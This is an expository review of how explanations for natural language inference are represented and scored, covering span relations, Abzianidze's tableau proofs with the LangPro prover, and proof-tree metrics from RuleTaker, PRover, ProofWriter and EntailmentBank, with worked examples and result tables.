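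Some phrases are not continuous. In "the driver slowed the car down", "the car" splits the verb "slowed down". A single pair of start and end offsets can mark either "slowed", which omits part of the verb, or "slowed the car down", which includes the object. A format can allow several spans for each part, but many systems leave out discontinuous phrases. In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2022) used the words highlighted by e-SNLI's annotators to train and test their system, and skipped every hypothesis whose highlighted words were not consecutive.

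Explanations also need a fixed list of relation names, and researchers have chosen different ones. Abzianidze classes the relation between "hover" and "fly" as subsumption, Ray Choudhury and colleagues as "hypernym", and Wu and colleagues as "entailment". Translating between lists can lose information. "Many" and "few" can't both be true of the same birds, but both can be false if the number is moderate. With "all" and "not all", exactly one must be true, so denying one establishes the other. An older scheme of seven relations, by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning, has separate names for these two cases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call both "antonym", and Wu and colleagues turned both into "contradiction" when they converted the seven relations into their own three.

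The hardest problem is knowledge that appears in neither sentence. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts 3,108 human explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reasoning. The most common kind, about 31% of the total, relies on norms, customs or typical causes that the premise does not state. In one pair, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both explanations would probably be recorded as "sweatshirt" excluding "tank top", and a program would count them as identical. Using offsets to remove differences in wording can therefore also hide differences in reasoning. This could happen often, since the explanations of 61.2% of the pairs used more than one kind of reasoning.

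A bare record can also overstate what the explainer meant. One e-SNLI explanation says that a race track is not *usually* in someone's yard, but the record would turn this into the claim that a race track is never in a yard. A dataset could let explainers add background facts as separate sentences, but this would bring back the variation in wording that the offsets were meant to remove.

### Deriving a label from span relations

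Several research groups have built systems that judge spans and then calculate the sentence label from those judgments. Stacey and colleagues divide the hypothesis into spans around its noun phrases and join neighbouring spans into longer ones. A neural network compares each span with the whole premise. If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction. If none does but the premise doesn't support at least one of them, the label is neutral. If the premise supports every span, the label is entailment. For a hypothesis about a man in a wetsuit leaving the water with a surfboard, the system found only "carrying a surfboard" unsupported, so it chose neutral.

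The system labelled 90.33% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, slightly less than the 90.77% for the same kind of network given whole sentences, but it also shows which part of the hypothesis decided the label. This makes it possible to find mistakes that the label alone would not reveal, such as when the system treated a person as a man although the premise did not mention gender. But Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the judgment about each span is as opaque as any other neural network's output, and may still depend on shortcuts.

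They also tested the spans against the e-SNLI highlights. A span that contained all the highlighted words counted as correct if the system gave it the label of the sentence pair. The system got 84.75% correct when trained on sentence labels alone, and 88.29% when also trained on the highlights. The test is fairly lenient, because a long span around the right words also passes, and the system never has to identify which words in the premise matter. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes a system that does the opposite, extracting spans as separate facts and judging whether each one entails, contradicts or leaves open the whole hypothesis.

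Wu and colleagues link phrases in one sentence to phrases in the other, which is closer to a list of lexical relations. Their system pairs two phrases when each is the most similar to the other, and labels the pair as entailing, contradictory or neutral. It combines these labels using much the same rules as Stacey and colleagues. To provide a reference for comparison, three researchers annotated 100 SNLI sentence pairs by hand. An earlier trial with people unfamiliar with the task had produced low agreement.

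The score is an F-score over word positions, calculated separately for each type of relation. Wu and colleagues take the geometric mean of the precision in the premise and the precision in the hypothesis, and do the same for recall, so a system scores zero if either side of its links is entirely wrong. Linking "hover high" to "fly" would score 0.83. A system also gets full marks if it divides "a kid in red" into "a kid" and "in red", which sensibly avoids disputes about phrase length. But because the method pools all the words linked by the same type of relation, it would also accept "a kid" linked to "in red" and "in red" linked to "a child".

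| | Sentence labels correct | Entailing phrases | Contradictory phrases | Neutral phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators compared with each other | – | 84.71 | 71.01 | 55.12 |
| System, phrases alone | 79.36% | 82.44 | 44.10 | 44.69 |
| System, phrases with sentence context | 87.56% | 69.91 | 39.97 | 43.31 |

A system's score for these explanations means little without knowing how well annotators agree with each other. On neutral phrases, two careful annotators score only 55 against each other, so a system that scored 55 would agree with a person as well as another person does.

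The two versions of the system also show that better labels can come with worse explanations. Adding information about the whole sentence to each phrase raised label accuracy by eight points but lowered the score for entailing phrases by more than twelve. Wu and colleagues think the extra information lets the system skip the phrase-by-phrase reasoning, work out the sentence label directly, and attach it to whichever phrases produce that label under the rules.

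A newer system has a similar weakness. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, translate each sentence into a logical formula made of small statements such as "dog runs". Their system learns which statements in the premise entail or contradict those in the hypothesis, and a logic program calculates the label from these links. The system is trained only on sentence labels, and different sets of links can produce the same label, so Feng and Bikakis warn that a correct label does not guarantee correct links. In a separate test on pairs of statements from SNLI and MultiNLI, the system recognised at least 96% of the entailing pairs but fewer than half of the neutral ones, so it often reported a link where there was none. It also allows each statement in the hypothesis only one source in the premise, and 11% of a sample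 of 2,000 errors involved a statement that needed several sources together.

### Why a correct list can still be incomplete

Abzianidze accepts that a program can check relations between spans but considers these relations incomplete as explanations. A list of relations omits how they combine with the rest of the sentence, which matters when a program has to calculate a label from them.

"Few birds fly" entails "few birds hover" because all hovering birds are flying, but the rules for combining spans get this wrong. Wu and colleagues' scheme labels the pair "fly" and "hover" neutral, and so labels the whole inference neutral. The SpanEx guidelines likewise treat a more specific word in the hypothesis as a sign of a neutral label. Such rules work well on SNLI partly because fewer than 5% of its pairs, by Wu and colleagues' count, contain an explicit quantifier such as "few" or "every".

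Word order causes errors even in sentences without quantifiers. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "the doctor paid the actor", although every content word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This pair comes from HANS, a test set built from such cases. Stacey and colleagues' system scored between 50% and 51% on it, no better than guessing between the test's two labels, and the ordinary network they compared it with scored only slightly higher. A list of word relations cannot record who paid whom, or how "few" affects the verb that follows it. A proof has to include both, because each of its steps depends on how the words fit together in the sentence.

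## Building a proof tree for a premise and a hypothesis

The tableau method comes from formal logic, where Evert Beth and Jaakko Hintikka each published work on it in 1955. Abzianidze applies it to terms that stay close to the sentences' wording, so a reader can follow the proofs without knowing much logic.

### How a tableau works

A tableau starts with a description of a counterexample, a situation in which the proposed label would be wrong. For entailment, this means the premise is true and the hypothesis is false; for contradiction, both are true. Each line of the tree, called an entry, consists of a statement and a sign, T for true or F for false. Rules break entries down into simpler ones. When a rule leaves two possibilities open, the tree splits into two branches, and everything above the split still holds in both. A branch closes when two of its entries cannot both hold. If every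 branch closes, no counterexample exists, which proves the entailment or contradiction.

Abzianidze (2020), in *Natural Theorem Proving for Natural Language*, gives a short proof that "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly". Without the steps that only rearrange words, it looks like this:

```
1  Not all birds fly.         T   premise
2  Some bird does not fly.    F   hypothesis
3  All birds fly.             F   from 1
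4  c is a bird.               T   from 3
5  c flies.                   F   from 3
 |
 |-- 6  c is a bird.          F   from 2
 |      closed by 4 and 6
 |
 |-- 7  c does not fly.       F   from 2
     8  c flies.              T   from 7
        closed by 5 and 8
```

Removing "not" from entry 1 reverses its sign, which gives entry 3. If it is false that all birds fly, there must be at least one bird that doesn't, and the rule for "all" introduces the name c for it. The name has to be new because this bird might not be anything already mentioned in the proof. Under entry 2, there is no flightless bird, so either c is not a bird or it is false that c does not fly. The first possibility conflicts with entry 4 and the second with entry 5.

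A branch that stays open may describe a real counterexample. Suppose the premise is "Many birds fly" and the hypothesis is "Many birds hover". One branch will contain something that flies without hovering, and it stays open because flying does not entail hovering. But a branch can also stay open because the program lacks a fact. Abzianidze's theorem prover, LangPro, could not prove that "Someone is holding a hedgehog" entails "Someone is holding a small animal", presumably because its lexical relations did not include hedgehog ⊑ small animal.

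LangPro builds two trees for each pair of sentences, one for entailment and one for contradiction, and chooses the relation whose tree closes. It returns "neutral" if neither tree closes or if both do (Abzianidze, 2017, *LangPro*), so a neutral result comes without a proof. Both trees can close only if the premise, as LangPro interprets it, contradicts itself.

### A proof that splits on "or"

The first of the two proofs in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* uses a pair from an older NLI dataset. The premise is about "the drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease" and states that they "work best the earlier you administer them". The hypothesis is "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs", and the label is entailment. With "AD" for the disease, Abzianidze builds the tree as follows:

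```
1  The drugs that slow down or halt AD
   work best the earlier you administer them.  T   premise
2  AD is treated using drugs.                  F   hypothesis
3  d: drugs that slow down or halt AD          T   from 1
4  d: drugs                                    T   from 3
5  d: slow down or halt AD                     T   from 3
 |
 |-- 6  d: slow down AD                        T   from 5
 |   8  AD is treated using d.                 F   from 2 and 4
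 |      closed by 6 and 8
 |
 |-- 7  d: halt AD                             T   from 5
     9  AD is treated using d.                 F   from 2 and 4
        closed by 7 and 9
```

Since the premise is about certain drugs, entry 3 introduces d to stand for them. The word "that" works like "and", so d is a drug (4) and slows down or halts the disease (5). The "or" in entry 5 splits the tree into one branch where d slows the disease down and another where d halts it. Abzianidze counts both as treating the disease. But according to entry 2, no drug treats the disease, and d is a drug, so in both branches it is false that the disease is treated using d.

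Entries 8 and 9 are identical. A prover that applied entry 2 to d before splitting the "or" would need to write the statement only once, so the same argument can produce two different trees.

The proof also depends on the relations slow down ⊑ treat and halt ⊑ treat, which are true of drugs and diseases but not of brakes and trains. Even for drugs, the relations omit the condition that someone uses the drug as a treatment. A drug might slow Alzheimer's disease as an unnoticed side effect. In the second half of the premise, people administer the drugs, which rules this case out, but the proof never uses that half. All the branches close and the conclusion is right, but a careful reader could still say that the explanation omits a reason.

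### Monotonicity, and many birds against few

The second proof, which LangPro produced, depends on how words such as "many" and "few" affect whether a sentence stays true when a more general or more specific word replaces one of its words. "Many" is *upward monotone* in its verb phrase, which means that a true sentence stays true when the verb phrase becomes more general. For example, if many birds hover, then many birds fly. "Few" is *downward monotone* in its verb phrase, so a true sentence stays true when the verb phrase becomes more specific. If few birds fly, then few birds hover.

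A word's monotonicity can differ between its two positions. "Every", for example, is downward monotone in its noun and upward monotone in its verb phrase. In the 2020 slides, Abzianidze illustrates this with "Every man who consumed alcohol devoured most snacks", which entails "Every young man who drank beer ate some snacks". In the noun and its relative clause, "young man" is more specific than "man", and "drank beer" is more specific than "consumed alcohol". In the main verb phrase, "ate" is more general than "devoured", and "some" is weaker than "most". LangPro lists about 20 words with properties of this kind.

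Some of these properties depend on how the word is read. Abzianidze made "few" downward monotone in its noun too, so that LangPro could prove that "Few committee members are from southern Europe" entails "Few female committee members are from southern Europe". This inference is valid if "few" means a small number, but it can fail if "few" means a small share. Suppose a committee of 100 has five women, who are also its only southern Europeans. Then only 5% of the members are from southern Europe, but all of the female members are.

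In full, the tableau for the contradiction between "Many birds hover high" and "Few birds fly" has seven entries:

```
1  Many birds hover high.    T   premise
2  Few birds fly.            T   hypothesis
 |
 |-- 3  c hovers high.       T   from 1 and 2
 |   4  c flies.             F   from 1 and 2
 |   7  c hovers.            T   from 3
 |      closed by 4 and 7, because hover ⊑ fly
 |
 |-- 5  Many birds fly.      T   from 1 and 2
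     6  Few birds fly.       T   from 1 and 2
        closed by 5 and 6, because many | few
```

Applying the monotonicity rule once to entries 1 and 2 produces entries 3 to 6, split across two branches. In the left branch, something, called c, hovers high but does not fly. In the right branch, everything that hovers high also flies, so "fly" is at least as general as "hover high", and "many birds hover high" implies "many birds fly". Entry 6 repeats entry 2 to place it next to the entry it conflicts with.

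The left branch needs one more step because the lexical relation is between "hover" and "fly" and does not include "high". A rule for modifiers removes "high", since anything that hovers high hovers. LangPro can't apply this rule to every modifier, because a fake diamond, for example, is not a diamond.

The left branch doesn't include the fact that c is a bird, so closing it requires hover ⊑ fly to hold for everything that hovers. Someone might object that a hovercraft hovers without flying. A rule that also recorded that c is a bird would need only the weaker claim that hovering birds fly, which is a better explanation for the same conclusion.

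The same tree proves that "Few birds fly" contradicts "Many birds hover high", because a proof of contradiction starts from the same two assumptions whichever sentence is the premise. Reversing an entailment requires a new tree with the signs swapped.

### Turning logical terms into words of the sentences

The trees above contain readable English, but LangPro works on terms whose brackets show what applies to what. "Some bird does not fly" becomes roughly `some bird (not (do fly))`. First-order logic, the usual choice for theorem provers, writes it as ∃x(bird(x) ∧ ¬fly(x)), "there is an x that is a bird and does not fly", which has no part corresponding to the phrase "some bird". It also has no direct way to express "most". A *natural logic* is a logic whose formulas stay as close as possible to the original sentences. LangPro's version keeps "some bird" together and can directly represent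 words like "most" and "many".

This lets a program turn the terms back into words. Each term corresponds either to a phrase in one of the sentences or to a phrase with a gap, such as "Alzheimer's disease is treated using ...", where d fills the gap. The program can replace `bird` with "birds", the form in the sentence, and record its character offsets. Abzianidze wants reference proofs in this form so that a system can explain an inference without also having to learn a logical notation. Such a proof uses the exact word forms of the premise and hypothesis, so entry 3 of the birds proof would be "hover high" with c beside it, without the added "s".

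Abzianidze also recommends removing steps that change only the arrangement of a term. In the slides, the proof that some bird does not fly has 14 numbered entries. Two only mark closed branches, and four only regroup the words. For example, one entry applies "not all bird" to "fly", and the next applies "not all" to "bird" and "fly". LangPro needs these steps because each rule works only on input in a certain arrangement, but they add nothing to the reasoning. Removing them also shortens the right branch of the proof.

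A second kind of clutter comes from the proof search. *Learning as Abduction* (Abzianidze, 2020) presents a three-branch tree for the entailment from a boy cradling a hedgehog to a person holding an animal. The tree that LangPro built for this pair had 53 entries in eight branches, because a prover applies rules before it is clear which ones will help. Anyone who turns such output into a reference proof has to remove the irrelevant steps, or a system will lose marks for leaving them out.

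### How LangPro gets from sentences to a proof

LangPro first sends each sentence to a parser, a program that works out the sentence's grammatical structure. Thirteen rewriting rules then correct structures that would give the wrong meaning. For example, "nobody" becomes "no person" so that the rules for "no" can apply. LangPro then converts the result into a logical term. Some sentences have several terms because they can be read in more than one way. "Every man loves some woman" can mean that all the men love the same woman or that each man loves a woman who may be different. To keep things simple, LangPro uses only one term per sentence, so it may miss a proof that depends on another reading.

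The prover has about 80 rules for these terms. According to Abzianidze, around a quarter come from a tableau system that Reinhard Muskens published in 2010. Abzianidze collected the rest by hand while studying example problems, and they cover, for example, passives, prepositions and adjectives.

Some of the rules compensate for parser mistakes. *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* (Abzianidze) gives an example in which one sentence denies that any man is mixing vegetables in a pot and the other states that a man is doing so. The parser attached "in a pot" to the mixing in one sentence and to the vegetables in the other, which hid the contradiction. A special rule treats the two structures as equivalent and closes the branch. This gives the right label, but the step is odd as part of an explanation because no human reader would need it.

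The lexical relations come mainly from WordNet, a large database of English words. LangPro does not work out which sense of a word a sentence uses, and by default it accepts a relation that holds for at least one sense. That is probably why it proved that "A person is folding a sheet" entails "A person is folding a piece of paper", although a sheet can also be bed linen and annotators had labelled the pair neutral.

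LangPro is fast enough for collecting proofs. With a limit of 50 rule applications, it classified 100 parsed pairs in an average of 3.5 seconds. An optional component finds phrases that the premise and hypothesis share and treats each as a single unit. On the training part of SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of short sentences, this raised accuracy from 75.24% to 80.80%. It also removes the proof steps inside the shared phrases, so the length of a pair's proof can depend on whether the component is on. A dataset of reference proofs would therefore need to use the same settings throughout.

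### How reliable the proofs are

LangPro's results have improved over the years on the test half of SICK, a dataset Marco Marelli and colleagues published in 2014. Precision here is the share of the relations LangPro proved that match the dataset's label. Recall is the share of entailments and contradictions that it proved.

| Version of LangPro | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
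| 2017 | 82.1% | 97.4% | 60.3% |
| 2020, without learned relations | 83.0% | 97.6% | 62.2% |
| 2020, with learned relations | 84.4% | 94.3% | 67.9% |

Neural models label SICK pairs more accurately than LangPro, but Abzianidze chose LangPro as a source of explanations because its proofs are readable and rarely support the wrong label. Human annotators average about 84% on SICK. The position paper gives LangPro's accuracy as 84% and its precision as 94%, the figures for the 2020 version with learned relations. The only other logic-based system with similar accuracy, ccg2lambda, has a precision of 84%.

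The learned relations come from working backwards from failed proofs. When LangPro fails to prove a training pair labelled as entailment or contradiction, a program finds lexical relations that would close the open branches. It gives priority to small sets of short relations, discards those that conflict with known ones, and keeps a set only if it improves accuracy on the training data. In 2020, this produced 312 relations.

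Abzianidze checked these learned relations by hand and judged only 26.6% to be correct. He judged 28.8% to be wrong, 28.9% to have their two sides reversed, and 15.7% to hold only in certain contexts. The program learned star ⊑ sky, meaning that every star is a sky, from a pair in which looking toward the stars entails looking toward the sky. It learned that every dog is a bulldog from another pair, which had a doubtful label.

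Adding these learned relations raised label accuracy by 1.4 points, but they harm explanations, because a proof that uses star ⊑ sky reaches the right label for a false reason, and a system that copied it would get a perfect score. The version without learned relations therefore seems a better source of reference proofs. It proves fewer pairs, but its precision is over three points higher, and its lexical relations come from WordNet instead of from guesses about what would close a branch.

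Some of LangPro's apparent errors are labeling errors in SICK. In one pair, the premise is that a soccer ball is not rolling into a goal net, and the hypothesis is that a soccer ball is rolling into a goal net. In another, the premise is that a couple is not looking at a map, and the hypothesis is that a couple is looking at a map. The pairs have the same form and LangPro proved a contradiction in both, but SICK labels the first a contradiction and the second neutral. In one run on the test half of SICK, LangPro proved a relation for 1,336 pairs, and its answer differed from the dataset's label for only 33 of them.

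When a proof and a dataset label disagree, Abzianidze proposes that experts examine the pair, and expects them to find LangPro's label correct in many cases. This review should catch many proofs of the wrong label, but not proofs that reach the right label through a false lexical relation, because no disagreement would prompt a review. To find those proofs, someone has to check the lexical relations directly. This is feasible because many proofs share the same relations, and a person has to judge each relation only once.

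### The proof bank

Abzianidze estimates from the size of existing NLI datasets that LangPro could provide proofs for at least 20,000 of their pairs, mostly from SICK, SNLI and four smaller sets that focus on matters such as negation and monotonicity. The estimate looks cautious, since it is less than 2% of the more than one million pairs that human annotators have labelled. By comparison, the EntailmentBank dataset has about 2,000 trees that explain answers to school science questions, and trained annotators spent around 20 minutes on each. At that rate, 20,000 trees would take more than 6,600 hours.

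The pairs would not be a fair sample of NLI, because the collection could include only inferences that LangPro can prove. On SICK, about half of the entailments and contradictions it missed needed lexical knowledge it lacked, and about a quarter needed a missing rule. For example, it failed to connect "A policeman is sitting on a motorcycle" with "The cop is sitting on a police bike". A system could therefore do well on the proof bank without being able to explain inferences that depend on everyday knowledge, which are common in SNLI. Many of the proofs would also have the same structure with different words. Abzianidze regards this as a useful test of whether a system can generalise, but 20,000 proofs would contain far fewer patterns of reasoning.

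In the February 2025 revision of the position paper, Abzianidze wrote that work on the proof bank had started, but did not give its current size or a release date. Later work has gone in other directions. *The 5th Workshop on Natural Logic Meets Machine Learning* (Abzianidze and de Paiva, 2025), the programme for a meeting that August, includes two talks with Abzianidze as an author. One, with Mădălina Zgreabăn and Tejaswini Deoskar, presented MERGE, a test of whether NLI models generalise when expressions in a problem are replaced. The other was about how often natural logic and machine learning actually meet. No title in the programme mentions a proof bank.

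### Inferences the method does not cover

A tableau proves only what must be true if the premise is true. Abzianidze accepts that the framework cannot accommodate abduction or induction, two weaker kinds of inference that are common in everyday reasoning. Someone who sees wet streets and infers that it has rained is using abduction, because rain is the best explanation but not the only possible one. Someone who has seen many white swans and expects the next one to be white is using induction. LangPro's learning method does use abduction, but only to find new lexical relations, and the proofs remain deductive.

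The position paper also names three gaps within deduction: counting, comparatives and intensional contexts.

LangPro has difficulty with counting because its rule for number words drops the number. Given "Two people are riding a bike", the rule introduces a single person who is riding a bike. This is enough to prove a contradiction with "Nobody is riding a bike", since one rider refutes that sentence, but the rule can lead to errors when the number matters. One problem in FraCaS, a small test suite that linguists wrote in the 1990s, pairs "Just one accountant attended the meeting" with "Some accountants attended the meeting". The answer key labels the pair a contradiction, because the plural implies more than one accountant, but LangPro proved an entailment.

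Comparatives need rules about order. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, but that step doesn't follow from any relation between the individual words. The premise about Alzheimer's drugs contains a related construction, "the earlier you administer them", and the proof succeeds only because it doesn't depend on analysing that phrase. At the August 2025 workshop, Yosuke Mikami, Daiki Matsuoka and Hitomi Yanaka presented work on this gap, a logical inference system for comparatives in Japanese.

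In an intensional context, a sentence describes what someone believes, wants or looks for, and the thing described need not exist. "Ann caught a unicorn" entails that there is a unicorn, but "Ann is looking for a unicorn" does not. A rule that introduced a unicorn named c in both cases would prove something false. LangPro has some rules for verbs of this kind, and it correctly answered 92% of the 13 FraCaS problems on attitudes, but 13 problems are too few to show that it handles intensional contexts in general.

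## Scoring a proof tree without rule labels

Scoring a system's proof tree automatically requires a way to compare it with the reference proof in the dataset. Abzianidze proposes a task in which the system returns a tree and its lexical relations but does not name the inference rule behind each step. Abzianidze recommends the F-score for lists of lexical relations, but the position paper gives no formula for trees. The available formulas come from two other datasets, RuleTaker and EntailmentBank, whose proofs look rather different from tableaux.

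### Four measures of agreement

A program can compare two proof trees in at least four ways, listed here from the most lenient to the strictest:

- *Node match* compares only the entries and ignores how they connect.
- *Edge match* compares the links between entries, one link at a time.
- The *step F-score* compares whole steps. A step consists of everything a rule used and everything it added, and it counts as correct only if all of this agrees with the reference.
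- *Whole-tree match* is exact match applied to the entire tree.

Node match and edge match can be F-scores, which give partial credit, or all-or-nothing scores, which require every node or every edge to be right.

An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose a system finds all seven entries of the birds tableau but attaches "c hovers" to the wrong branch:

```
1  Many birds hover high.    T   premise
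2  Few birds fly.            T   hypothesis
 |
 |-- 3  c hovers high.       T   from 1 and 2
 |   4  c flies.             F   from 1 and 2
 |
 |-- 5  Many birds fly.      T   from 1 and 2
     6  Few birds fly.       T   from 1 and 2
     7  c hovers.            T   from 5   (reference: from 3)
```

In the reference tree, entry 7 follows from entry 3 and closes the left branch, because c hovers but does not fly. In the system's tree, entry 7 does not follow from entry 5 and the left branch stays open, so the tree does not prove anything.

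Node match is nevertheless perfect. The reference has nine edges, since entries 3 to 6 each depend on both sentences and entry 7 depends on entry 3. The system has eight of these and one wrong edge, so its edge F-score is 0.89. The reference has two steps, one that splits the tree and one that adds entry 7. The system gets only the split right, so its step F-score is 0.5. If each new entry counted as a separate step instead, four of the five would be right and the score would be 0.8.

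A harmless difference can also lower the scores. In the Alzheimer's proof, a prover could write the repeated entry "AD is treated using d" once, above the split, instead of once in each branch. The table compares the scores of this shorter, valid tree and the broken birds tree, each measured against its own reference.

| Measure | Birds, one node misplaced (invalid) | Alzheimer's, one entry fewer (valid) |
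|---|---|---|
| Node match (F-score) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Edge match (F-score) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Step F-score | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Whole-tree match | 0 | 0 |

The broken proof scores higher than the valid one on nodes and edges, and whole-tree match gives both the same score. The step F-score correctly ranks the valid proof higher, but two hand-picked cases are not enough to show that it usually would.

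The links in this example run from the entries a rule used to the entries it added. This assumes that the format keeps the "from" notes when it drops the rule names. Basing the links on an entry's position in the tree instead would be a mistake. Abzianidze points out that a link in an EntailmentBank tree means that some sentences entail another, whereas the entries on a tableau branch jointly describe one possible situation. Swapping entries 3 and 4 changes their order but not the situation they describe.

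### Comparing entities that have no offsets

A tableau entry consists mostly of words from the premise and hypothesis, so a program can compare it by character offsets. For example, the entry "many birds fly" combines characters 0 to 10 of the premise ("many birds") with characters 10 to 13 of the hypothesis ("fly"). The comparison must also include the sign, because "c flies" marked true and "c flies" marked false are opposite claims.

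The name c, however, occurs in neither sentence. The proof introduces it for something that hovers high but does not fly, and another system might call the same thing x. To compare the two trees, a program has to find a one-to-one pairing of the names in one tree with those in the other that makes the trees agree most closely. This takes little computation when there are few entities, because two names allow two pairings and five allow only 120.

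The pairing has to stay the same throughout the tree. Suppose a system writes that c hovers high and that e does not fly. If the program compared each entry separately, it could pair c with the reference's c in one entry and e with the same c in the next. Both entries would match, even though the system's tree contains no contradiction, since one bird can hover while another does not fly. The reference's branch closes only because both of its entries are about c.

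Repeated words are a smaller problem, as in lists of relations. If a system builds "many birds fly" using "birds" from the hypothesis, a scoring program could accept either occurrence of the word, since the choice does not affect the meaning.

### Proofs built from numbered sentences

RuleTaker, which Peter Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither offsets nor names for new entities, because its proofs consist of numbered sentences. Each problem contains facts and rules in simple English and a statement that the system must judge true or false. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, give an example in which the statement is "Charlie is quiet". Five of the sentences matter:

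```
fact 5     Charlie is big.
fact 16    Charlie is blue.
rule 11    If someone is blue then they are kind.
rule 12    Kind people are young.
rule 18    If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
```

Proof:     fact 16 -> rule 11 -> rule 12 -> rule 18 <- fact 5
```

Charlie is blue and therefore kind. Being kind makes Charlie young, and being both big and young makes Charlie quiet. To give this proof, a system only has to select the right sentence numbers and connect them, so there is no wording to compare.

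Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) built PRover, the first system to produce such proofs along with its answers. It is a neural network that decides which facts and rules belong in the proof and which of them to connect. The researchers counted a proof as correct only if its nodes and edges exactly matched a reference proof, but when a question had several reference proofs, matching any one was enough. By this standard, 87.1% of PRover's proofs were correct. On a set of problems whose facts and rules people had reworded, 95.4% of the proofs matched. The scoring needed no adjustment for these problems because each fact and rule kept its number.

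ProofWriter, a much larger model that writes its proof as text, reached 96.2% on the same test as PRover. It also writes the intermediate conclusions, such as "Charlie is kind", but Tafjord and colleagues ignored them in this comparison because PRover does not produce them. Both systems do worse on deeper questions, where depth is the length of the longest chain of rules in the proof.

| Depth | Questions | PRover, matching proofs | ProofWriter, matching proofs |
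|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 4,434 | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 2,915 | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 2,396 | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 2,134 | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 2,003 | 65.1% | 86.4% |
| All | 20,192 | 87.1% | 96.2% |

Answer accuracy does not fall with depth. At depth 5, both systems judged 99.3% of statements correctly, but about a third of PRover's correct answers came with a proof that did not match.

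Part of the decline comes from scoring a proof as correct only if the whole tree matches. A depth-5 proof has about seven edges, and PRover gets six of them right on average. With partial credit for each correct edge, it would score about 86%. If the errors fell on edges at random, only about 34% of these proofs would have all seven edges right. In fact 65% do, so the errors must cluster in a minority of proofs. Whole-tree match does not distinguish between slightly wrong and mostly wrong proofs in that minority.

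It also gives different kinds of errors the same score of zero. Of the incorrect node sets PRover produced at depth 5, 42% were only missing nodes and 25% only had extra ones. A missing fact usually breaks a proof, while an extra one may be irrelevant to an argument that is otherwise sound.

RuleTaker no longer separates good systems well. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) tested systems on a version of it with questions up to depth 3, some of which have no answer. Their system's proofs were correct on 99.2% of the questions, and an iterative version of ProofWriter reached 99.7%.

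### Questions with thousands of proofs

Giving credit for any reference proof is fair only if the references include every valid proof. RuleTaker meets this condition because its problems are small enough for a program to list all the proofs. Even so, Tafjord and colleagues note that some questions at depth 5 have more than 3,000 proofs. The number grows this large because the ways of reaching each intermediate conclusion multiply. For example, if a proof needs five intermediate conclusions and each can be reached in five ways, there are 3,125 combinations.

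Matching a system's proof against the reference proofs is almost the same as checking whether it is valid, provided the dataset lists every valid proof. If the dataset gives only one, matching only tests whether the system chose that proof, so a question with 3,000 valid proofs would have 2,999 that score zero.

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) made finding all the proofs part of the task in *MULTIPROVER*. About 13% of the questions have more than one proof, rising to 23% at depth 5. The researchers calculated precision as the share of a system's proofs that exactly match a reference, and recall as the share of reference proofs that the system finds. Their strictest score requires the right answer and the complete set of proofs. PRover returns one proof per question, and the same output gets 87.1% when any one proof is enough but 81.2% on the strictest score. Their system, multiPRover, got 85.5%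 on the strictest score.

A system cannot do well on this task by returning extra proofs in case they are correct. When the researchers made a version of PRover return three proofs for every question, it found 86.7% of the reference proofs, but two thirds of the proofs it returned were wrong. A perfect system limited to one proof per question would find only 92% of the reference proofs.

Alternative proofs of the same answer may have very little in common. In one of the paper's examples, the text states the answer, so one proof is a single fact, but longer proofs derive the same answer from rules. Node match or edge match between a short proof and a long one would be close to zero. Any measure that gives partial credit should therefore compare a system's proof with every reference proof and keep the highest score.

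### Trees that contain new sentences

The trees in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) are harder to score because they contain sentences that the system has to write. The paper's dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of trees for school science questions. The leaves of a tree are facts from a collection, the root is a hypothesis that combines the question with its answer, and the inner nodes are new sentences that follow from the nodes below them. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps.

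Two people are unlikely to word an inner sentence in the same way, so the scoring program first has to work out which inner nodes correspond. It does this without reading the sentences. For each inner node, it collects the leaves underneath and compares them with the leaves under each inner node of the reference, using the Jaccard similarity:

- Jaccard similarity = leaves under both nodes / leaves under either node

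A node that rests on facts 1 and 2 has a similarity of 2/3 to one that rests on facts 1, 2 and 3. The program pairs each of the system's inner nodes with the reference node that has the highest similarity, then calculates four scores:

- *Leaves:* whether the tree uses the right facts.
- *Steps:* whether each step has exactly the right inputs.
- *Inner sentences:* whether each new sentence means the same as its partner in the reference.
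- *Whole tree:* whether leaves, steps and inner sentences are all correct.

For the inner sentences, the program uses the learned metric BLEURT and accepts any pair that scores above 0.28. Dalvi and colleagues chose this threshold using 300 sentence pairs they had graded by hand. In their analysis, BLEURT accepted 88% of the good matches but also 20% of the bad ones. BLEURT probably works better here than on whole explanations because the leaves largely determine what an inner sentence should say, so most of the variation is paraphrase.

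The researchers trained EntailmentWriter, a model with 11 billion parameters, on three versions of the task. In the easiest, it receives only the facts that the reference tree uses. In the next, it also receives 15 to 20 irrelevant facts, and in the hardest, it must find the facts in the full collection. The table gives the share of the 340 test trees that were entirely correct in each respect.

| What the model receives | Leaves | Steps | Inner sentences | Whole tree |
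|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 89.4% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 35.3% |
| Relevant and irrelevant facts | 48.8% | 27.7% | 31.5% | 25.6% |
| The full collection | 3.8% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

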